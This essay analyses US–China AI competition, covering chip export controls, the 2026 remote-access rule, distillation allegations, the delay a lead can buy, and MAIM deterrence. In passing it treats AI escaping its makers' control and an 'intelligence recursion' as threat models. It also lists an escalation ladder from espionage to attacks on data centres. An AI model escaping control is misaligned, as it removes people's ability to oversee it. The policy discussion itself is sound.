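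Amodei also supports three bills on chips, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. The MATCH Act would press allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment, the AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say over chip sales to rivals, and the Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is less sure that anyone should slow down yet. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes preparations that would be worth making even if the danger turned out to be small. The government would set thresholds at which automated AI research becomes severely risky, and companies that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI through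 the economy. The recommendations on China aim to extend the American lead, to allow more time for managing risks and give the United States more leverage in negotiations. Other recommendations would speed up work on verification and keep an agreement possible.

Anthropic and the institute therefore both treat the lead as useful for diplomacy, but Amodei wants companies to start slowing down now, while the institute wants the government to be able to slow them down later.

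### How chip controls work

Advanced AI chips pass through a long supply chain, and at several stages only a few companies in the world can do the work.

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns, and the Dutch government does not let it sell them to China. Chinese chipmakers use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead. These need several passes to print a comparable pattern, so the chips cost more and are more often faulty. DUV machines also need spare parts and regular maintenance, which is why Anthropic wants controls on servicing as well as on sales.

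Taiwan's TSMC then manufactures the chips that Nvidia and others design. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it, and China cannot yet produce it at scale. A shortage at any of these stages limits the number of finished chips, even if a country does well at the others.

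Restrictions on chips stop China from buying computing power, and restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory stop it from making its own chips. If the United States dropped either, China could more easily get around the other. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy and a former Biden official, says in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the question is how long America and its allies can control the technology before China develops its own. He expects hardware to remain an American advantage for several years.

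Most companies in the chip supply chain are not American, but US law can still apply to them through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, goods made abroad may require an American licence if their maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. TSMC relies on such tools, so it needs US permission to make certain advanced chips for Chinese customers, even when no American company takes part in the sale. The United States can therefore restrict the trade without a treaty, but the controls work better when the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments enforce similar rules, because they can inspect the factories and punish the companies directly.

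The US Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, handles the licences. A seller applies, and the bureau considers how powerful the chip is, where it is going, who will own it and what they will use it for. It can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. It also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy goods others could buy without one.

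#### The H200 exception

Since the Trump administration relaxed its policy, approved Chinese buyers can get Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line, which remains off limits. Buyers pay a 25% surcharge on the H200, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. Some H200s went to Chinese companies including Tencent and ByteDance in 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the quantity was trivially small.

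The numbers are small partly because of American law and partly because, as NDTV reports, Beijing has avoided the H200 to develop its own chip industry. That makes it hard to judge what would happen if Washington allowed unlimited sales. Chinese AI companies want the chips, but their government might not let them buy many.

#### The rule on remote access

Until November 2026, American controls covered chip shipments but not the use of chips over the internet, so a Chinese company that could not import a Blackwell chip could still rent one in Malaysia. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia.

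On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, due to take effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule creates a new control on what chips are used for. Anyone who knows that certain advanced chips are going to a data centre, in any country, needs a licence if the data centre will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The control also covers companies with headquarters in Macau or in other countries under an American arms embargo. It applies to subsidiaries whose ultimate parent company is based in any of these places, and to companies that rent through an intermediary.

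The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 750 H100s, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. A 200,000-chip frontier cluster has more than 250 times as many chips.

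Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule can also cover chips already in place if the operator later rents them to a Chinese company. Sellers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and must treat missing information as a warning sign.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that American officials see an unacceptable risk that chips sent there will end up in China or with other restricted buyers. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report what they ship. Officials will decide other applications case by case, considering how well the destination enforces export controls, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions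 On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Washington could also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

The rule has some weak points. It adds up computing power across data centres only if they share resources or workloads, so a Chinese company might stay under the threshold by renting a few hundred chips at each of many separate sites. That would help it serve customers more than train one very large model, because such training requires the chips to work closely together. The rule also exempts systems used only to recommend products, services or content, so a regulator would have to check that a ByteDance cluster did nothing else. Sellers could also miss hidden ownership, because they can check only the documents that customers provide.

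The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity abroad before the rule arrived, and that Nvidia lobbied against it, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that Singapore was reviewing the rule the day after its release. Malaysia's trade minister had just announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The host governments will strongly influence how well the rule works, because American officials can refuse further shipments but need permission to search a building in Johor.

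### What the controls have achieved

The controls seem to have restricted China's supply of computing power much more than the quality of its models.

| What the figure measures | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output of AI computing power as a share of Nvidia's, 2026 | 4% | Anthropic |
| The same share, 2027 | 2% | Anthropic |
| Computing power of top US laboratories relative to Chinese ones | about 16 to 1 | ChinaTalk |
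| Average delay before Chinese models match the US frontier | about 7 months | ChinaTalk |
| Difference in performance between the best US and Chinese models | 2.7% | Hindustan Times |

The Huawei percentages come from an analysis of both companies' production plans, so the 2027 figure is a forecast. The 2.7% gap comes from Stanford HAI's 2026 index and measures the difference in test scores. It is compatible with the seven-month gap because two models can score similarly even if one came out much later.

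The seven-month average gap comes from Epoch AI, as ChinaTalk explains in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Epoch dates each model by its public release. ChinaTalk's analyst thinks the true gap is about two months longer, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

The Institute for Progress calculated that a 16-to-1 advantage in computing power should by itself give a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. It attributes the difference between that figure and the seven-month lead to distillation, which it estimates gives Chinese laboratories back about six and a half months. The controls may therefore be limiting hardware about as well as their supporters hope, while Chinese laboratories make up part of the difference by other means.

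Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, warned a House committee against attributing all of China's progress to copying. He said that distillation can improve a model only so much and that American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese papers. Anthropic responds to this kind of argument by saying that better algorithms multiply the value of computing power but do not replace it. Finding such algorithms also takes many experiments, and a laboratory with more chips can run more.

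Nobody has measured how much of the American lead is due to export controls. American companies were ahead before 2022, and Chinese ones are short of capital as well as computing power, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. The best evidence for the controls comes from Chinese executives. According to Anthropic, leaders of top Chinese laboratories name the shortage of computing power as a main constraint and blame export controls for it. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of American chip supplies "huge, really huge".

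#### What smuggling is worth

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Anthropic notes that American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Tech Portal reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years and has come under scrutiny, but denies diverting any to China.

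Based on the Institute for Progress estimate, better enforcement could add roughly four months to the lead. A 16-to-1 advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months. Foreign data centres supply about two-fifths of China's AI compute, by ChinaTalk's earlier estimate. If a third of the rest is smuggled, removing both sources would leave China with about 40% of its current compute. The American advantage would rise to 40-to-1 and the expected lead to about 17 months.

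That lead is within Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months, but only if Chinese laboratories also stop learning from American models. If they kept making up half the difference that way, perfect enforcement against chip smuggling and rental would extend the lead only from six and a half months to about nine.

This estimate is probably generous. The chips already smuggled into China will keep running for years, and a study that Anthropic cites puts the overall American advantage at only about 11-to-1 even with stronger restrictions. At a little over three months per doubling, that is a lead of about 11 months, not accounting for any copying.

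### How much delay a lead can buy

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower whose speed is fixed. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in six months. If the leader works at half speed, it loses half a month of progress every month, so the follower needs a year to catch up. Either way, the leader gives up six months of progress. In general, a leader can delay its work by a total equal to its lead before the follower overtakes it.

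| Lead | Time until overtaken if the leader stops | At half speed | At three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 7 months (Epoch AI's average gap) | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 12 months (Anthropic's lower target) | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| 24 months (Anthropic's upper target) | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |

The present lead is therefore too short for what Amodei wants to do with it. He hopes for an extra year or two, which would use up all of a 12- to 24-month lead and is much longer than the seven months measured so far. A cautious government could not use all seven, because it would want to keep some in reserve in case it had overestimated the gap.

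Chip controls help more if they keep slowing the follower down. If the follower moves at 80% of the leader's normal speed, the leader can also slow to 80% indefinitely and keep its full lead. Over two years, the leader can delay by its original six months plus 20% of 24 months, or nearly 11 months in total, without falling behind. In general, over a time *T* it can delay by up to *L* + (1 − *v*)*T*, where *L* is the lead at the start and *v* is the follower's speed as a fraction of the leader's normal speed.

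The follower falls further behind only if the ratio of the leader's computing power to its own grows. If the leader always has 16 times as much, the follower stays the same number of months behind. Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's is expected to fall from 4% to 2%, which would add about three months to the gap over a year if China depended on Huawei alone.

Several proposed safety measures would delay AI development by less than the length of the lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled Amodei's waiting period for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version. If it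 kept to that throughout, the delays would be about two and four weeks respectively. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but even the delays from the longer waiting period are shorter than a seven-month lead.

Ordinary safety rules may shorten the lead even less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. If that means 2% less effective compute, the lead would shrink by about three days at the rate in the Institute for Progress estimate. This is a good answer to politicians who say that testing and reporting requirements would hand victory to China.

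Lifland objects that such small delays would not make anyone safe. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead is much shorter than that. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. The United States would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing the race while trying to hold China back.

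The disagreement is mostly about how long safety research will take. A strong chip policy might give researchers a year, but no realistic export control will give them ten. If they need ten, the United States will need China's agreement whether or not it keeps its lead. Nobody knows how long the research will take, and AI companies hope that AI itself will speed it up.

Amodei also says that companies can slow down without sacrificing America's lead. This is impossible if China advances at a fixed speed, because each month of delay uses up a month of lead. It becomes possible if controls slow China at least as much as caution slows the United States, or if, as ChinaTalk argues, Chinese progress depends partly on learning from American models.

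### Objections to the controls

The most common objection is that controls speed up the development of China's chip industry. A Chinese company that cannot count on Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei customers, revenue and experience it would otherwise have to compete for. Xi Jinping is also spending heavily to make China self-sufficient at every stage of AI production, according to NDTV.

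Anthropic answers that China began its large chip programmes years before the controls. The Made in China 2025 plan and the state's main semiconductor investment fund both predate 2022, yet Chinese chipmakers are still far behind. The cloud executive who stressed the importance of American chips also dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 supports Anthropic's reply, because it suggests that the government wants domestic chips even when American ones are on sale. But the controls may still have made a difference, since they may be why Chinese leaders no longer trust a foreign supplier, and the threat of future restrictions could have the same effect as restrictions already in force. The output figures are a better guide to the next two or three years than to the next fifteen, because Huawei can fall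 further behind Nvidia while still learning to make chips that would eventually free China from the controls. That hardly matters if transformative AI arrives by 2028, as Anthropic expects, but if it takes until the 2040s, the controls may have stopped working long before then.

Critics also think the controls destroy the trust that any later agreement would need. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while asking for restrictions to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

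Xiang identifies a real difficulty, because controls do nothing to reassure a government that races mainly out of distrust of its rivals. Such a government cannot know whether the country ahead will use its lead for safety or for military dominance, and American officials often talk about dominance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American policy shifted from preventing anyone from misusing advanced AI to holding back China. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a bitter and fairly capable laggard cuts corners because it has no safer way to win.

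Supporters believe that strength makes negotiation easier. Anthropic says that the prospects for productive talks are best when the United States has a large advantage, and the Institute for Progress also expects a longer lead to bring more leverage. A little evidence suggests that controls and talks can coexist. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents while the controls on the most advanced chips were still in force. However, an incident channel doesn't require either side to give up any capability, so the agreement is weak evidence of whether China would accept limits on its AI while the United States denied it chips.

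China can also retaliate. It dominates the supply of rare earths, which go into precision missiles and drones, and American data centres use many Chinese components, as NDTV explains. Under a 2025 truce, Beijing guarantees rare earth supplies in return for lower tariffs. Every new chip restriction puts that deal at some risk, which helps explain why Washington was slow to act on smuggling in Southeast Asia. Trump's tariffs had also alienated several countries whose help he needed there.

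Countries that find American chips hard to get may turn to China instead. Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, and American officials hurried to make a counteroffer. Anthropic's recommendation to promote American exports is partly a response to this risk, but it is in tension with a rule that makes five more countries ask for licences. Huawei's small output limits what it can offer for now.

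Another objection is that a lead gives limited protection against risks that cross borders. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* criticises Amodei's approach as governance by a closed group of states. A pathogen designed with the help of a frontier model, or an AI that escaped its makers' control, would threaten members and non-members alike. A lead delays when a Chinese laboratory can build such a system but does not make the laboratory more careful once it can. If Chinese companies test their models as little as Anthropic says, the delay is valuable only if somebody uses it to develop defences, or safety methods that those companies would adopt.

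## The case that one country's restraint also slows the others

Supporters of unilateral restraint think that when the leading country stops, its followers slow down too, because they copy much of its work and then have less to copy. Its rivals also have less reason to hurry, and its warnings become more believable because it has given something up. If followers instead advanced at the same speed whatever the leader did, a six-month lead would allow only six months of delay.

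The head of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international pause, argues in a personal capacity, not on the group's behalf, that a pause by one country is safer than no pause. If the United States stopped making AI more capable, the argument goes, its competitors could no longer copy American frontier research and would need longer to reach the same insights themselves. The campaigner also thinks every developer has a moral duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, whatever others do, although it would be best if everyone paused and then agreed on safety standards.

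### Katja Grace's case for slowing down

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) for people who feared AI but dismissed slowing it down as hopeless. She argues that slowing down deserves serious thought and tentatively supports it. Slowing down could mean less money for AI in general, a shift of effort towards safer work, or a halt to some kinds of system until researchers are confident that they are safe. She doesn't propose that one country stop regardless of the others.

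Grace argues that people have often held back valuable technologies out of caution. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The closest parallel to AI is genetic manipulation of humans. Many countries have barely pursued it, even though it could make them more competitive and they never formally agreed to abstain. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. Grace thinks similar rules on AI could appear in many countries without a treaty, because every rational government should worry about losing power to machines it cannot control.

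Human gene editing offers no prospect of a military advantage within a few years, so it is weak evidence about a government that wants strategic dominance. It is better evidence about governments that mainly want to avoid disapproval or disaster.

Grace also uses simple games to question whether AI development is an arms race. In one, building AI costs 1 unit, a lone builder takes 10 from the other player, and there is a 50% chance of everything being destroyed if anyone builds. A player who builds alone gets −1 on average, compared with 0 if both hold back, so this is another assurance game.

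In a second model, a player has reason to hold back even against a rival that is certain to race. Each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and half the benefit of its safety work spills over to the other. The rival does no safety work. AI that its makers have failed to align has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. A player that puts all its effort into safety gives up its 50% chance of winning but takes the rival halfway to full safety, which is worth more in the model. Grace says her models probably aren't very good and that their results are sensitive to the numbers. This model's result also depends on the rival using someone else's safety research.

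She thinks even a delay of a couple of years would be valuable. Researchers would have longer to work, governments would change, and public opinion can move quickly, as it did at the start of the Covid pandemic.

### What a costly halt tells a rival

Some argue that a country makes its warning believable by accepting a sacrifice to halt its own work. They can point to Richard Nixon, who renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it.

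But a halt can be a trick. In the two-state game with the lower risks, racing alone beats mutual restraint by 4.5 points. A state with those beliefs could stop for a few months, wait for its rival to stop too, and then start again. The rival therefore has good reason to doubt a halt that is easy to reverse. A government could make its halt more convincing by cancelling data centres or admitting foreign inspectors, but cancelling data centres would make it harder to resume if the rival carried on.

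A halt would also do little to slow a rival that was racing for dominance and not out of fear.

### Research, staff, open models and theft

Followers can learn much from the leader without access to its models. Published papers explain some methods, and a product launch shows that an approach works, as OpenAI's o1 did for reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that notable innovations come mostly from the laboratories with the most computing power. Its examples are modern language models, reasoning models and scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more data and computing power. OpenAI and Google developed all of these, and laboratories with fewer chips could then try to replicate them. An American halt would leave Chinese engineers with no new American work to learn from, but they would still have everything already public.

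Staff who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, and a government cannot remove what they have learned, even if it enforces trade secrets law. For now, this movement of staff seems to favour the United States. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and Epoch AI reports that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay.

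Open-weight models give followers much more, because other developers can modify them or use them to train new models. A US law could forbid American companies to publish new ones, but it could not recall copies already downloaded, and it would not apply to Chinese companies, which release many of their flagship models this way. American developers learn from Chinese models too. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data.

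Stealing a model's weights would give a follower the whole model at once. The American allegations of 2026 mostly accuse Chinese companies of collecting the outputs of American models, which the owners make available to customers, rather than taking the weights. But AI companies have weak security, so theft by a capable state is a serious possibility. Better security could prevent some of it, and a halt would leave thieves with no newer model to take, but existing models would still be worth stealing.

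### The dispute over distillation

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that distillation originally meant only training one model to match the probabilities that another assigns to possible answers. Developers now mostly train on the other model's answers, often collected through a paid online service. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. American companies object when competitors secretly distill their models in violation of their terms of service.

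Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made the February allegation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. In September, Anthropic published much larger numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

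| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

These numbers come from a competitor of the accused companies. The American think tank SCSP noted in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's earlier counts. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much a company gained from them. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

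In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made a stronger claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They describe distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They say it makes development significantly faster, but give no figure. Some of their dates are also hard to reconcile. They list GPT-5, released in August 2025, among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although R1 appeared early that year.

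The most heated dispute concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make K3. A Moonshot employee replied sarcastically that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also reports that several AI experts saw no evidence for the charge.

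The reply about dates is weaker than it sounds. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Fable 5 was restricted on 12 June, which suggests it was available earlier, more than a month before K3's launch. A developer can also add another model's answers late in training without starting again. The Insider's *Китайские власти пообещали ответные меры на угрозы США наказать разработчиков Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot denies the charge and credits changes to its model's architecture.

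Chinese officials say the accusations are groundless and hypocritical. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. American companies do use it. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) mentions that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. This answers the charge that distillation is unfair, but Chinese progress could still depend heavily on American models.

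AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* quotes the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". If that were literally true, China could never pass the point where American companies stopped after an American halt. China's foreign ministry attributes the country's progress to self-reliance, which, if correct, would make such a halt much less effective.

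### Would secrecy work as well as a halt?

Anthropic found no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the public. A government could therefore cut off direct access to the newest models by restricting their release. Development could continue, so the leading country would not give up any of its lead.

Perfect secrecy would also keep rivals from copying a company's AI. The risk of copying is therefore a reason to prefer a halt to secrecy only if secrets leak, for example through departing staff, theft or products that reveal what is possible. Supporters of a halt can reply that a company developing AI in secret might still lose control of its system, and that its rivals would have reason to fear what it was hiding.

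Restricting access to released models is also difficult. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers buy logs of conversations from other people's legitimate accounts. The security agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that requires no account. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to act as teachers. A ban on Chinese customers would not stop Chinese companies from using those models or the answers they have already saved.

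### How much extra delay dependence buys

Let *d* be the share of the follower's normal speed that depends on the leader's progress. If the leader stops, the follower slows to 1 − *d* of its normal speed. A leader that is *L* months ahead can therefore stop for *L*/(1 − *d*) months before the follower catches up. With a six-month lead and *d* = 0.5, the leader can stop for twelve months, compared with six if the follower's speed did not depend on the leader's progress.

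The total delay is the same if the leader slows down instead of stopping. If the leader works at half speed and *d* = 0.5, the follower moves at three-quarters of its normal speed and gains a quarter of a month on the leader every month. It catches up after 24 months. By then the leader has delayed its own work by 12 months.

| Lead | *d* = 0 | *d* = 0.25 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
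| 6 months | 6 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| 7 months | 7 | about 9 | 14 | 28 |
| 12 months | 12 | 16 | 24 | 48 |

The formula assumes that the follower slows down as soon as the leader stops. In practice, the follower might continue at full speed until it had absorbed everything the leader had already done. A seven-month lead would then last only seven months, even if *d* were 0.5.

The follower would slow down after catching up, so the halt could still delay dangerous AI worldwide. If the follower took seven months to catch up and then moved at half speed, and the leader never resumed, the most advanced AI two years after the halt began would be 8.5 months of normal progress beyond the point where the leader stopped, instead of 24. That is a 15.5-month delay for a government that only wants such AI to arrive later, but a government that wants to stay ahead would lose its lead after seven months.

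Nobody has measured *d*. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese models would be about 13 months behind without distillation, instead of about six and a half, which gives only a rough range for *d*. If what Chinese companies have copied does not help them advance further on their own, they would need 13 months to reach the point where American companies stopped, so *d* would be 0.5. If it helps as much as their own discoveries would, they would need six and a half months, and *d* would be zero. Some of the progress attributed to distillation may have come from better Chinese algorithms, and the estimate leaves out what Chinese companies gain through papers and staff.

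People who follow Chinese AI closely tend to give low estimates of how much distillation contributes to its progress. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a stronger model's outputs help a laboratory get started on reasoning, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* says that ending distillation would temporarily set back some laboratories. Independent companies would suffer most, while large ones such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data. This difference matters because the leader has to worry about the serious rival that depends least on distillation, not the average one.

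Test scores cannot settle the question because, as SCSP points out, they don't separate China's own advances from gains due to distillation. A long interruption of Chinese access to American models would provide better evidence, especially if researchers could compare companies that had relied on those models with those that had not.

### Objections to stopping first

Critics say that an early halt wastes a lead that will be more valuable later. When AI becomes really dangerous, a leader with a rival close behind may be unable to stop and fix a problem. Amodei's point that weak models teach researchers little about dangerous ones also supports halting later. Grace herself lists a version of this objection, which is that a country able to slow down only a limited amount may do better to do so later.

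A country that saves its lead for later cannot count on still having it. SCSP's reading of an index that combines more than 50 tests puts the American lead over China at roughly 26 points in September 2023, only 3 in January 2025, and about 9 that November. The United States lost most of its lead in the 16 months to January 2025 without having stopped for safety. If Chinese laboratories are becoming more independent, an American halt would slow them more today than in a few years.

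A short halt also uses up less of the lead than critics sometimes suggest. Stopping for *m* months uses up *m*(1 − *d*) months of lead, so a three-month halt would use up a month and a half at *d* = 0.5 and three months at *d* = 0. It might be worth losing that much to find out how a rival responds. The objection is much stronger against a halt of several years, which would use up the present lead unless *d* were very high.

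Strict rules could push research to countries with laxer ones. Companies could rent computing power abroad, and the researchers most willing to leave might be the least careful. But frontier development would be hard to move quickly because of the chips and electricity it needs, and the United States could refuse export licences for the chips.

It has much less control over people. Researchers stay in America partly for the pay and the chance to work at the frontier, and a halt would take away both unless somebody paid them to do other work. Grace's suggestion of moving money from risky research to safer work would help. If many researchers left anyway, the follower would gain their skills while losing a leader to copy, so *d* could overstate the benefit of a halt.

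Critics also expect a sudden jump when the halt ends, because chips keep improving and accumulating while nobody trains larger models. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, a dollar would buy about 1.7 times as much after a two-year halt and 16 times as much after a ten-year halt. Existing models would also become more capable during the halt, because developers could afford to let them work longer on each problem.

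A government could reduce the jump after a halt by limiting purchases of AI chips during the halt and then raising the permitted size of training runs in steps. But if other countries were still racing, the government would be under pressure to lift the limits all at once. Chips that American companies stopped buying might go to their foreign rivals, so a unilateral halt would still need export controls. An American stockpile would make the return to development more abrupt but would help the United States catch up if its restraint failed to slow anyone else.

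## The case for deterring or sabotaging a dangerous programme

A holdout state can ignore foreign laws, get chips despite export controls and carry on after everyone else has stopped. Its rivals could still disable its programme, or threaten to, without its consent or a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

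Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, describe a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each great power threatens to sabotage any rival's AI project that could escape control or give that rival dominance over everyone else. If the powers believe these threats, none of them starts such a project.

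### How the threat would work

Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a rival's project to build it endangers a state whether or not the rival can control the result. A rival that keeps control could develop weapons that cancel other countries' nuclear deterrents, and one that loses control would put every country in danger. A government that foresees this has reason to act before the project is finished.

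*Superintelligence Strategy* gives the highest priority to deterring an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of development would take one year, and a lead of a few months could become overwhelming.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an order of escalation:

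1. Espionage against developers' communications, staff and buildings
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing a model or quietly spoiling a training run
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
4. Physical attacks on the same sites
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI

They expect physical attacks to be usually unnecessary. If both governments know the order of escalation in advance, the target can recognise a warning and stop, and is less likely to mistake a limited attack for the start of a war.

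"Superintelligence Strategy" claims that MAIM already describes the situation between the United States and China. It says that spies can easily get into most AI companies and that nobody can defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and would be hard to cool and enlarge, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Any government that tried to build superintelligence alone would therefore have to expect to lose the project.

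There is little outward sign that the threat of sabotage restrains anyone. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research institute RAND, observes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think in these terms so far. This doesn't refute MAIM, which is mainly a prediction about the last stage before superintelligence, but the claim that rivals already feel restrained rests on reasoning, not on their observed behaviour.

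Hendrycks and colleagues admit that states would have to work to maintain the standoff. They want large data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and an understanding that nobody will fortify them. They cite as a precedent the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They also want inspections, so that states don't have to rely on spying alone.

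### How likely sabotage must be to succeed

The threat of sabotage deters a rival only if its expected loss from sabotage exceeds its expected gain from racing. In the two-state game described earlier, a state that accepted the lower risk figures gained 4.5 points by racing against a rival that held back. Suppose sabotage has probability *s* of permanently ending that state's project, in which case the state loses *c* points. The expected value of racing is then 4.5(1 − *s*) − *cs*, so the threat deters the state only if *s* is greater than 4.5/(4.5 + *c*).

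| Loss if sabotage succeeds | Chance of success needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 1 point (little more than the money spent) | 82% |
| 5 points | 47% |
| 20 points (the project and much else) | 18% |

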